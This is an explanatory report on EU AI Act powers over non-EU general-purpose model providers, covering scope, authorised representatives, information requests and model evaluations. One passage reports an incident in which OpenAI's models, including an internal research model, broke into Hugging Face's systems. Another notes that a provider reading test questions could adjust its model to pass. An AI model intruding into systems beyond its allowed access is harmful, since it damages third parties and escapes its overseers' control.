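# EU powers to evaluate and sanction general-purpose AI model providers based outside the EU

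## Who the rules cover and where EU authority stops

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its articles deal with AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool for screening job applicants. Chapter V deals with the large models behind many of those products and the companies that make them. Few of the best-known makers are European. In July 2025, shortly before Chapter V began to apply, The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) listed Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as examples of developers with models in scope. Of these, only Mistral has its headquarters in the EU.

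The EU AI Act binds a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou once that company offers a general-purpose model on the EU market. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can then demand documents from the company, test the model, restrict its availability in the EU and impose fines. But Commission officials cannot enter the company's offices or seize its bank account in its home country. The effectiveness of these powers against a foreign developer therefore depends on what the Commission can achieve without such measures.

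### Making rules abroad and enforcing them abroad

International lawyers distinguish a state's authority to make rules that cover conduct or companies abroad (jurisdiction to prescribe) from its authority to compel compliance, physically or by seizing assets (jurisdiction to enforce). Jurisdiction to enforce normally ends at the state's own border.

Suppose France bans a dangerous toy and a shop in Texas keeps shipping it to French customers. France may apply the ban to the shop and fine it. French bailiffs may collect the fine from the shop's bank account in Paris. To collect it from the shop's account in Dallas, France needs an American court or agency to act on its behalf, and American law determines whether one will.

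The same limit applies to the EU, although it is not a state, and the relevant territory is that of its 27 member states rather than France. A fine does not by itself transfer any money, but an uncollected fine remains valid under EU law and can still hurt a company that later wants an office, a bank account or a large customer in Europe.

Article 2(1)(a) of the AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether they are "established or located within the Union or in a third country", meaning any country outside the EU (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act's scope is wider for AI systems, because under Article 2(1)(c) a foreign provider can be covered merely because someone uses the system's output in the EU. That provision does not mention models, so whether the Act covers a foreign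 model developer depends on whether it places the model on the EU market.

### Which models, and which companies

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be integrated into many different products. The definition gives no numerical threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets these articles, add one. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations and it can generate text or speech, or images or video from a text prompt. A floating-point operation is a single calculation on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A total of 10²³ is typical for a model with about a billion parameters, the internal values that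 training adjusts. The threshold is only an indication. For example, a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even if its training took 10²⁴ operations.

Providers of some of these models have extra duties because the models present systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The European Commission's examples, given in a set of answers from December 2024, include easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and disinformation or harmful discrimination at scale. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to present systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, based on criteria such as its number of users.

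Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the 10²⁵ threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Bertuzzi also reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. If the threshold stays where it is, more foreign companies will come under the heavier duties every year without any change in the law.

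The classification also depends on computing data held by the developer. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate their computing use before the main training run starts, and it accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. A provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must prove this, and the extra duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the company for that failure. But it must first find out about the model, and for a laboratory outside the EU it may have little evidence beyond published benchmark results and outside estimates.

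Chapter V imposes duties only on a model's provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. An employer that buys its staff licences for a model already on the EU market is not a provider, nor is a website that only hosts a model somebody else has uploaded. A company that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider if the change is significant. The Commission normally considers a change significant if it used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

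### The EU market as the trigger

Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, and a free release can qualify. The Commission's guidelines list the usual routes: an interface that lets other companies' software use the model, a cloud service, a website chatbot, a mobile app, or a public repository from which anyone can download the model. None of these routes requires an office in Europe. A laboratory in Hangzhou that uploads a model for download can become a provider under the Act even if it has no staff or contracts in the EU.

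Harder cases arise when a model reaches the EU through another company's product. Suppose a developer in California supplies its model to a firm in Seoul, which builds it into an app that it sells in Germany. The European Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market when the app arrives there, and treats the Californian developer as the provider. But if the developer has excluded use of the model in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the provider's duties pass to the firm in Seoul. A developer can therefore avoid the Act's duties through its supply terms, leaving the Commission to pursue a smaller company that may know far less about how the model works.

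Models that a developer uses only inside its own business are the most disputed case. The dispute gained practical importance in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's own technical report, a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. Andrš (2026) noted this in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* and asked whether the Act applies to such models at all.

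It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that its developer uses only internally. The Commission's guidelines count internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to a product or service for third parties, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. But Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, finds four readings of Article 2(1) that would bring internal use within the Act and tests them against those exemptions, treating the research exemption as the most complex. If a model runs only on servers in California and serves only staff there, its link to the EU market looks weak on any reading, but the link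 looks much stronger if the same model helps to run a service that Europeans use.

The guidelines show how the Commission intends to interpret the Act when it begins a case, but they do not settle these questions. The Commission acknowledges that the guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with final authority.

### What providers owe

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, including details of training and testing, and give it to the AI Office on request. Providers must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm in the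 EU that deals with the AI Office for them.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate these models, including by deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and intrusion.

The AI Office can check very little of this on its own. The training summary is public, so its absence is easy to spot. But the provider holds the documentation and test results and controls the security of a data centre in Texas or Zhejiang. The AI Office learns about these from the provider or its representative, or by testing the model. A foreign provider's refusal to cooperate therefore matters a great deal.

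A developer that releases a model openly is exempt from the duties to keep documentation and to appoint a representative if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer publishes the model's parameters and makes no money from access to it. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

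The 2025 Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet these duties. Independent experts drafted its three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. A provider may sign the whole Code, leave out a chapter, or decline to sign and prove compliance by other means. The Commission promises in its guidelines to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Providers that don't sign can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. These differences give a foreign provider a reason to sign, but only if it takes the prospect of enforcement seriously.

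### Who enforces, and from when

National regulators supervise many of the Act's rules on AI systems, but Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. According to Recital 162, an explanatory note to the Act reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88*, the purpose is to make the best use of expertise gathered at EU level. National authorities may ask the Commission to use its powers over a model.

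The AI Office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. Under Article 3(47), every reference to the AI Office in the Act means the Commission. A foreign company that receives a decision from the Office is therefore dealing with the body that also conducts the EU's trade policy. This dual role can help or hinder enforcement, depending on the politics at the time. By 2 August 2028 the Commission must report on whether the Office has enough powers and resources for its work.

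Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025. From that day the Commission could designate models as presenting systemic risk, but it could not sanction providers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They let the Commission request information (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92), require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model (Article 93), and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change these dates.

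Models that were already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission treats all versions that a provider derives from the same large training run as one model, whatever name the provider sells them under. In its published answers to questions about the Act, the Commission accepts that a version released now may therefore still qualify for the later deadline. Whether it does can depend on training details that the provider has not made public. If a company launched an apparently new model in late 2026 and faced a complaint, it might reply that the model descends from a training run of early 2025, and the AI Office would need the company's own records to disprove this.

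### Three positions a foreign provider can be in

Two foreign companies with identical duties can be very differently exposed to enforcement, depending on what each keeps in the EU.

A provider with an EU subsidiary and assets is the most exposed to enforcement. It has an establishment, meaning a stable presence such as a subsidiary or an office, not just customers. Courts in the member states can reach its staff, contracts and bank accounts, and it has a business to lose. Even so, collection is not automatic, because a parent and its subsidiary are legally separate companies. If the fine is addressed to a parent in California, someone has to show why money in the subsidiary's Dublin account should be used to pay it.

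A provider whose only presence in the EU is an authorised representative has given the Commission an address for correspondence and a local holder of its technical documentation, and possibly nothing else. The representative can be a hired outside firm, and the provider's engineers, computers and money can all be abroad. The Commission can open a case against such a company, conduct it properly, and still find no assets in the EU to seize.

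A provider with neither a representative nor assets in the EU may or may not be breaking the law. It needs no representative if its model presents no systemic risk and its release meets the conditions for open models. If it sells access to a closed model and has not appointed a representative, it is in breach from the first day. In both cases, the Commission has no one in the EU to deal with on the provider's behalf. It must rely on the provider's wish to keep European customers, any help the provider's home government will give, and companies in Europe that host the model or build on it.

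A company's presence in the EU can change. A developer under investigation can close a small European office within months, and one with growing European sales will eventually want staff there. A corporate group may also have an EU presence through a retail or cloud business even if its AI laboratory has none.

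## The authorised representative a non-EU provider must appoint

Article 54 of the AI Act requires a provider established outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market. The article also sets out the representative's tasks and an exemption from the requirement. Chapter V requires no other local presence from a foreign provider.

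### What Article 54 requires

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to authorise the representative, by written mandate, to act for it. The representative must be established in the EU, and one in any member state is enough for the whole Union. Article 54 sets no minimum for expertise, capital or insurance, so a provider can appoint its own European subsidiary, a law firm, or a company that sells this service. Many foreign businesses already know the arrangement. Friedl points out in a January 2025 note for the law firm Taylor Wessing that similar duties appear in EU rules on data protection, online platforms, cybersecurity and medical devices.

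Under paragraph 2, the provider must enable the representative to do its job. Paragraph 3 lists four tasks that every mandate must cover. The first is to verify that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met all its duties under Article 53 and, for a model with systemic risk, Article 55. This is demanding for an outside firm, because Article 55 extends to adversarial testing of the model and the physical security of the hardware. A small firm in Brussels can confirm that a file exists and looks complete, but it will mostly have to trust the provider on whether the tests were any good or whether a data centre in Texas is secure.

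The representative must also keep a copy of the technical documentation and the provider's contact details available to the AI Office and national authorities for ten years after the model reaches the market. For a model released this month, that period ends in December 2036. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what the documentation covers: the model's architecture, its training process, the data used to train and test it, its computing resources and its energy consumption. The list does not include the model's parameters, so officials cannot run the model using the representative's file.

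The other two tasks involve the authorities. When the AI Office makes a reasoned request, the representative must supply whatever information is needed to show that the provider complies. It must also cooperate in any action the authorities take over the model, including when another company has built the model into its own product. For example, a national regulator examining a German firm's recruitment tool that runs on an American model could take its questions about the model to the American developer's representative.

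The AI Office can ask for a copy of the mandate in an official EU language, but Article 54 does not require anyone to register the appointment or publish the representative's name.

Under paragraph 4, the mandate must let the authorities address the representative "in addition to or instead of the provider" on all compliance matters. Under paragraph 5, the representative must end the mandate if it considers, or has reason to consider, that the provider is breaching the Act. It must then immediately inform the AI Office and give its reasons.

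Paragraph 6 exempts providers of openly released models without systemic risk. This matters most for Chinese laboratories, many of which publish their models for download. A laboratory that trains an open model with more than 10²⁵ operations should have a representative in place before release. The Commission can also designate a smaller open model as posing systemic risk after its release, and Article 54 has no rule for that case. Since the model is already released by then, the sensible reading is that the duty begins with the designation.

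### What the AI Office gains

The representative is probably most useful for giving the Commission an address in the EU. Under the EU treaties, a Commission decision addressed to a particular company takes effect when the Commission notifies that company, and the time limit for challenging the decision in court also runs from notification. If the Commission has to deliver a decision in a city such as Hangzhou or San Francisco, the company may dispute that it arrived or that the method of delivery was lawful. A provider would struggle to claim it was unaware of a decision delivered to its representative's office in Dublin or Brussels.

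According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the representative can also file documents for the provider through EU SEND, the Commission's secure document platform. It can file notices that a model presents systemic risk, reports of serious incidents, and the safety reports that signatories of the Code of Practice must submit.

The local copy of the documentation is of limited use because the representative holds only what the provider has sent. If the provider stops sending updates, the copy becomes outdated, and the representative has no power to make the provider do anything.

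The duty to resign and report could in theory give the AI Office an early warning, since the representative sees documents that officials have not asked for. But the provider pays the representative, and a firm that ends a mandate loses the fee and perhaps other clients who hear about it. Where the representative is the provider's subsidiary, its directors would have to report their parent company to the regulator, and few seem likely to do so before the AI Office has found the problem itself.

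### Whether the representative can be fined

The AI Act does not appear to provide for fines on the authorised representatives of general-purpose model providers. Such fines would give representatives a stronger reason to check the providers' work.

Article 101, which covers fines for general-purpose AI models, applies to "providers" and does not mention representatives. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page lists the grounds for a fine: breaching the Act, failing to answer a request for documents or answering it misleadingly, ignoring a measure the Commission has requested, and refusing access to a model for testing. If a representative loses the file or ignores a letter, the Commission can fine only the provider, and only if it finds that the provider itself acted intentionally or negligently.

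Article 99 covers most other penalties under the Act, and lawyers have read it differently. Friedl's note concludes that representatives may face fines because they count as "operators" under the Act and Article 99(4)(b) lists them. But that provision, as reproduced in *Chapter XII* of an online edition of the Act, penalises breaches of "obligations of authorised representatives pursuant to Article 22", the parallel rule for high-risk AI systems such as tools for screening job applicants. It does not list Article 54. A chart by the law firm Steptoe connects the Article 99(4) fines with representatives for high-risk systems and assigns breaches by model providers to Article 101. Steptoe's reading is more convincing because it follows the text more closely. Friedl's note treats the two kinds of representative together throughout, and gives August 2026 as the start of both duties, which is a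 year too late for models.

A weaker argument for fines is that a member state's penalties under Article 99(1) could reach a representative that neglects its duties under Article 54. Article 99(1) requires member states to lay down penalties for operators, and since the European Union amended it in July 2026 it has referred to "any infringement of this Regulation by operators". Article 2(1)(f) names authorised representatives of foreign providers among those the Act applies to, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows.

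Probably nobody can fine a model provider's representative for doing its job badly. Article 54 is in Chapter V, which only the Commission may enforce, so a representative fined under it by a national authority would have a good defence. The new powers over AI systems in Articles 75 to 75d do not cover the representative either, because they apply to the providers of those systems and to deployers (users of a system) within the same group.

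### Representatives under other EU laws

EU legislators have made representatives liable in other laws. The strictest of the three closest parallels is the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017. If a manufacturer outside the EU has not met its obligations, Article 11(5) of that regulation makes its representative jointly and severally liable with the manufacturer for defective devices. An injured patient can therefore claim full damages from the representative, who must then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The representative must also have an expert in device regulation permanently available. A firm that accepts such a mandate has good reason to inspect the manufacturer's work, demand insurance and turn away bad clients.

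The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms and other intermediaries, also goes further than the AI Act. Its Article 13 requires a service without an EU establishment to appoint a legal representative and give it the powers and resources to cooperate with regulators. Under Article 13(3), regulators must be able to hold the representative liable for breaches of the law, in addition to any action against the service. The service must also give the national regulator the representative's name and address and make them public. Article 54 of the AI Act borrows the idea that authorities may address the representative instead of the provider, but it has no equivalent of Article 13(3).

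The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is less clear, and a court has ruled on the question. Article 27 requires many foreign companies that handle Europeans' personal data to appoint a representative. The article does not make the representative liable for the company's breaches, but Recital 80, in the preamble, says the representative "should be subject to enforcement proceedings" if the company fails to comply.

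In *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK Ltd* (2021), a claimant relied on that recital before the High Court in London. Rondon objected to a profile held by World Compliance, an American company whose database helps banks screen customers, and sued its representative, LexisNexis, rather than the company. The judge struck out the claim, holding that the GDPR does not let claimants sue representatives in the company's place. It gives representatives limited duties of their own, chiefly to keep certain records, supply information to regulators and act as a point of contact. The judge reasoned that if legislators had wanted so large a liability, they would have put it in the articles of the regulation rather than leaving it to a recital.

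The English ruling in *Rondon* does not bind courts in the EU, but its reasoning applies even more strongly to Article 54, because the claimant there could at least cite a recital and Article 54 has nothing comparable. The two other laws expressly impose liability, which makes the gap in Article 54 look deliberate, or at least hard for a court to fill.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive allows injured people to claim compensation from the authorised representative of a manufacturer outside the EU. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It is uncertain whether the directive covers a representative appointed for a model rather than a finished system. Even if it does, the compensation would go to victims and would not help the Commission collect a fine.

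### If nobody is appointed, or the representative resigns

If a provider needs a representative and has none, the Commission can require it to appoint one under Article 93. The Commission can also fine the provider under Article 101 for the original breach, and again if it ignores the requirement. Friedl adds that a persistent failure can lead the authorities to restrict the model. The Dutch data protection authority set a precedent for punishing the omission by itself when it fined the website Locatefamily.com for having no GDPR representative.

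Such a breach is easy to prove because officials need no technical evidence about the model. But the Commission would be pursuing a company that has chosen not to appoint anyone in the EU to receive official letters. A company that intends to ignore EU law loses little by skipping the appointment, and can more easily dispute later whether the Commission properly notified it.

The representative must end its mandate when it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, which is when the AI Office most needs a contact. Suppose a representative in Brussels discovers that its client in Asia has released a model with systemic risk without testing it. The representative ends the mandate and tells the AI Office why. The AI Office then knows about the breach but has lost its contact for the provider and possibly its access to the documents.

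Article 54 does not set a deadline for finding a successor or provide for a handover. It also leaves unclear whether the former representative must keep storing the file for the rest of the ten years, although the retention period suggests that legislators expected someone to. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, when a manufacturer changes representatives, an agreement must fix the end date of the old mandate and arrange the transfer of documents. Without such a rule, the AI Office would be wise to request the complete file as soon as it learns of a resignation, while the former representative still has it.

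### Whether a US parent with an Irish subsidiary needs one

Several American developers serve European customers through a company in Ireland. Whether they must also appoint a representative is uncertain, and depends on which company in the group is the provider and on what Article 54 means by "providers established in third countries".

On the most natural reading, the American parent needs an authorised representative. If the provider is a company in San Francisco, it is established in a third country however many subsidiaries it owns, and Article 54 makes no exception for corporate groups. The July 2026 amendment supports this reading, because its new Article 75(1) refers to systems and models developed by the same provider "or by providers forming part of the same undertaking". "Undertaking" is EU law's term for a business that may consist of several companies. The phrase therefore treats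 companies in one group as separate providers.

The opposing argument, that a provider with an EU subsidiary needs no representative, comes from data protection law, where a subsidiary can count as an establishment of its foreign parent. The GDPR requires a representative only from a company that is not established in the EU, and the Digital Services Act only from one without an establishment there. EDPO, a firm that sells representation, takes the same approach to the AI Act, listing "No establishment in the EU" among the signs that a business probably needs its service. EDPO has no commercial reason to understate the need, which gives the list a little weight, but it is a sales checklist with no legal analysis behind it. The AI Act also uses a different test, which is whether the provider is established in a third country. A company headquartered in California plainly is, even if it also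 has an Irish subsidiary.

A group could avoid the question by making the Irish company the provider. That company would contract with its parent to develop the model, and would place the model on the EU market under its own name. It would then owe all the Chapter V duties itself, including those for the security of computers in America. This would suit the Commission, which could address a fine to a company with staff and bank accounts in Dublin. For the same reason, a cautious parent may prefer to remain the provider and sign a mandate with its subsidiary, at almost no cost. The Irish company would then receive the Commission's letters, but the mandate would not make it liable for its parent's fine.

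No EU court has yet ruled on the point.

### Which companies serve EU users, and who has named a representative

The public is most likely to find a representative's name in the summary of training content that every provider must publish. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) has a field for the representative's name and contact details, marked as applicable only if the provider is established outside the EU. If an American company has an Irish subsidiary, its summary is therefore useful evidence of how it reads Article 54. The company can leave the field empty if it names the subsidiary as the provider, but should enter a representative if it names the parent.

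Providers were slow to publish these summaries. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found five after an exhaustive search up to 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. Some months later, before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August, Maynard counted summaries for eleven models from seven providers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*. Anthropic and xAI were still describing their training data in ordinary prose, without the template. Maynard's personal dataset may be incomplete, particularly as there is no central register and each company publishes wherever it likes.

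It is easier to tell from company documents which firm serves EU users. For example, Anthropic's transparency report under the Digital Services Act names Anthropic Ireland, Limited as the company that provides Claude.ai in the EU. This does not establish which company places the underlying model on the market, and it is not an appointment under Article 54. The same caution applies to every company in the middle column of this table.

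| Developer | Company serving EU users | Where a representative's name should appear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Ireland Ltd | Training summary for GPT-5.5, if OpenAI treats a non-EU company as the provider |
| Anthropic | Anthropic Ireland, Limited | Not public: no summary on the template |
| Google | Google Ireland Limited | Training summary for Gemini 3 Pro, on the same condition |
| Meta | Meta Platforms Ireland Limited | Training summary for Muse Spark, on the same condition |
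| xAI | X Internet Unlimited Company (Ireland) for the social network X, which offers the Grok chatbot; not clear for xAI's other services | Not public: no summary on the template |
| DeepSeek | No EU company known; its privacy policy names companies in China | Not public: no summary in Maynard's count |
| Alibaba | Not clear for its Qwen models; the group has cloud and retail businesses in Europe | Not public: no summary in Maynard's count |
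| Moonshot | No EU company known | Not public: no summary in Maynard's count |
| Zhipu | No EU company known | Not public: no summary in Maynard's count |

A missing name does not prove a breach, because a company may have appointed a representative and told only the AI Office. Maynard attributes most of the missing summaries to the later deadline for older models. That explanation is weaker for Anthropic, unless Fable 5, its flagship when Maynard wrote, shares a training run with a model that Anthropic offered in the EU before August 2025.

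The four Chinese laboratories may not need a representative for the models they release openly, though they would still have to publish training summaries. If the AI Office doubted that a model qualified for the exemption, and the laboratory had no one in the EU, the Office would have to ask the company in China.

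## Requests for documents and access to models

Articles 89 to 92 of the AI Act govern how the AI Office gathers information about a model. The Office can monitor providers, receive complaints and expert alerts, demand documents in writing, and test the model. Only monitoring is possible without the provider's help.

### How a case starts

Article 89 lets the AI Office take the actions needed to monitor providers, including checking whether signatories follow the Code of Practice. Officials can read training summaries and safety reports, pay for an ordinary chatbot account, or download an open model and run it on their own computers.

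Article 89 also gives downstream providers, meaning companies that build AI systems on a model, a right to complain. The Commission opened a channel for them two days before its enforcement powers began. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), complainants must identify themselves and explain the alleged breach, and the Commission will treat complaints confidentially.

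That promise may not reassure a small firm whose product runs on one American model. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) warned that a supplier could retaliate with worse access or higher prices, and asked for an explicit rule protecting complainants' identities. The final rules do not contain one. People who work with or for a provider can use a separate, anonymous whistleblower tool. When a laboratory is in California or Hangzhou, an insider may be the AI Office's only independent source on what happened during testing.

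Members of the public may also be able to start a case indirectly, by complaining to a national authority under Article 85. An authority that needed help with its own work could then ask the Commission to act. The Future of Life Institute suggests this reading in its overview of enforcement, but nobody has yet tested it.

Under Article 90, a scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. An alert needs a simple majority, and it must give reasons and name a point of contact at the provider. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. Because the panel can rely on information it has gathered itself, it could expose a foreign developer that never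 notified the Commission of a very large training run.

### Requests for information

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, plus any additional information necessary to assess whether the provider complies. The additional information is a broad category that could include internal test results or training records.

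Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider or its representative must reply. A lawyer may send the reply, but the provider remains responsible for any errors or omissions. The compliance news service GRIP reports in *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* that the first requests went to more than 30 providers.

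Article 91 applies only to the provider and its representative. The Commission cannot use it to question a cloud company that hosts the model, a customer or a former engineer, or to search an office. The Digital Services Act does let the Commission demand information from other businesses that may know about a suspected breach, interview people who consent, and inspect premises. To check a provider's answers under Article 91, officials mostly have to compare them with each other and with public evidence.

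Before requesting documents, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. It may hold another before requesting access to a model, to learn about the provider's own tests and safeguards. BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted this second dialogue to be compulsory. The Commission sensibly kept it optional, since a company could otherwise delay an evaluation by refusing to talk. An invitation to a dialogue restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine, even if the provider doesn't answer.

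### When the AI Office may test a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* page reproduces the two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office may evaluate any general-purpose model to check the provider's compliance if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which consists of member state representatives, but does not need the Board's consent.

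*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Commission's powers as a sequence that escalates from documents to testing to corrective measures. The law requires that order only on the first ground. If the AI Office is investigating systemic risk, it can request access to a model without first requesting documents. CCIA Europe, an association of computer and internet companies, argued in its *Consultation Response* (2026) that access should always be a last resort. Article 92 does not require this, although a decision to request access would be easier to defend in court if the AI Office had asked for documents first.

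Under Article 92(5), either the provider or its representative can supply information, but if the provider is a company, the people who legally represent it must provide the access. This makes practical sense, because a law firm in Brussels, for example, cannot give access to a model that runs in Oregon. When the provider is based outside the EU, the people who must provide access are usually outside the EU too.

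### The access the Commission can order

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* contains the detailed rules for evaluations. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

Under Article 2, the Commission orders access by a decision that specifies the technical means, the components of the model, the conditions and the deadline. The decision can also set minimum speeds and volumes, so that a provider cannot comply by offering a connection too slow for serious testing. The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" and may include:

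- access through an application programming interface (API), which lets the testers' software send requests to the model;
- internal access, which the regulation does not define;
- the source code;
- the model's weights, another name for its parameters;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it interacts with the model.

Access may extend to every level that the provider gives its own employees, and may go further, because the text includes the words "but is not limited to". The provider must also remove any technical or other constraints that would "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". An ordinary customer account would often be inadequate because of its daily limits and safety filters.

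Under Article 2(3), the Commission may require the provider to disable logging that could track or record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. If the provider could read the test questions, it could adjust the model to pass the test.

### Who does the testing

The AI Office can test a model with its own staff or appoint independent experts. Under Article 4, it can find these experts by publishing a call for expressions of interest and keeping a standing list of suitable applicants, by appointing members of the scientific panel directly, or by using the EU's procurement rules. These experts are separate from the outside evaluators whom providers hire under the Code of Practice, as the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for a workshop on those evaluators makes clear.

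When assessing an expert's independence under Article 3, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier evaluations for the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. Every expert must declare their interests and stay independent throughout the appointment.

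A provider can send reasoned observations if it thinks an expert is unsuitable, but it has no veto. The Commission may dismiss an expert if a change of circumstances puts their independence in serious doubt, if they fail to protect confidential information, or if the provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. That last standard is high, so a provider could rarely use it to stop an evaluation.

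Finding enough experts may be harder than appointing them. Christoph reported in May 2026 that the unit supervising models with systemic risk was small and that the pool of qualified outside evaluators was even smaller. Many of the people who know these models best work, or recently worked, for the companies that make them.

### What changed after the consultation

The Commission published a draft of the regulation in March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, quoted much of it. The table compares the draft with the final text on the points that matter most for evaluations.

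| Point | March draft | What commenters wanted | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of access | Long list, including weights, source code and employee-level access | BSA: remove those three. CCIA Europe: prefer APIs. Uuk: keep the list | List kept, but access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives |
| Logging | Commission may have it disabled and removed | BSA and CCIA Europe: delete this power. Uuk: keep it | Commission may have it disabled |
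| Changing the system's state | Allowed | BSA: allow inspection only | Allowed |
| Experts' interests | No declaration | Uuk: compulsory public declarations | Compulsory declaration |
| Objections to an expert | No procedure | CCIA Europe: a formal right to object | Provider may send observations |
| Dismissing an expert | No rule | Uuk: compulsory if independence is compromised | Commission may dismiss in three situations |
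| Length of an evaluation | No rule | Uuk: match it to the model's complexity and risk | No rule |
| Publishing findings | No rule | Uuk: publish a summary | No rule |

The Commission conceded little on access. The new requirement that access be appropriate is close to a proposal from AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, quoted by PPC Land, that access be "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". "Appropriate" is a looser word, but a provider could still argue in court that the access demanded was not appropriate. The draft had also asked for access in a "timely and effective manner", according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The final version requires it without undue delay and by a fixed deadline, which makes lateness easier to prove.

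Industry's best argument was for keeping access logs. CCIA Europe pointed out that they are part of the cybersecurity that Article 55 requires. BSA added that without logs a provider cannot check whether testers used its code or weights only for the stated purpose. Both suggested technical arrangements that would keep some logging without revealing the evaluation. The final rule leaves room for such arrangements, because the Commission may have logging disabled only as far as necessary. For example, a provider could still record that a tester had connected and how much data left its systems, without recording the tester's questions.

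BSA also pointed out that providers may have no right to give officials access to the computers their models run on, because these often belong to a separate cloud company. The final text does not solve this problem. A laboratory that rents servers in Virginia can give access to the model running on them, but perhaps not to the servers themselves.

Evaluators want model versions without safeguards because a model's refusals can hide what it is able to do. Uuk requested these versions, but the final text does not mention them. This omission probably matters less than it seems, because the Commission can ask for the same access if the provider's employees use such a version.

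### What testers can learn from each kind of access

Researchers usually distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, testers can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal data, and white-box access gives them full access to the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes an external regulator as the typical black-box investigator, because deeper access requires the cooperation of whoever holds the model.

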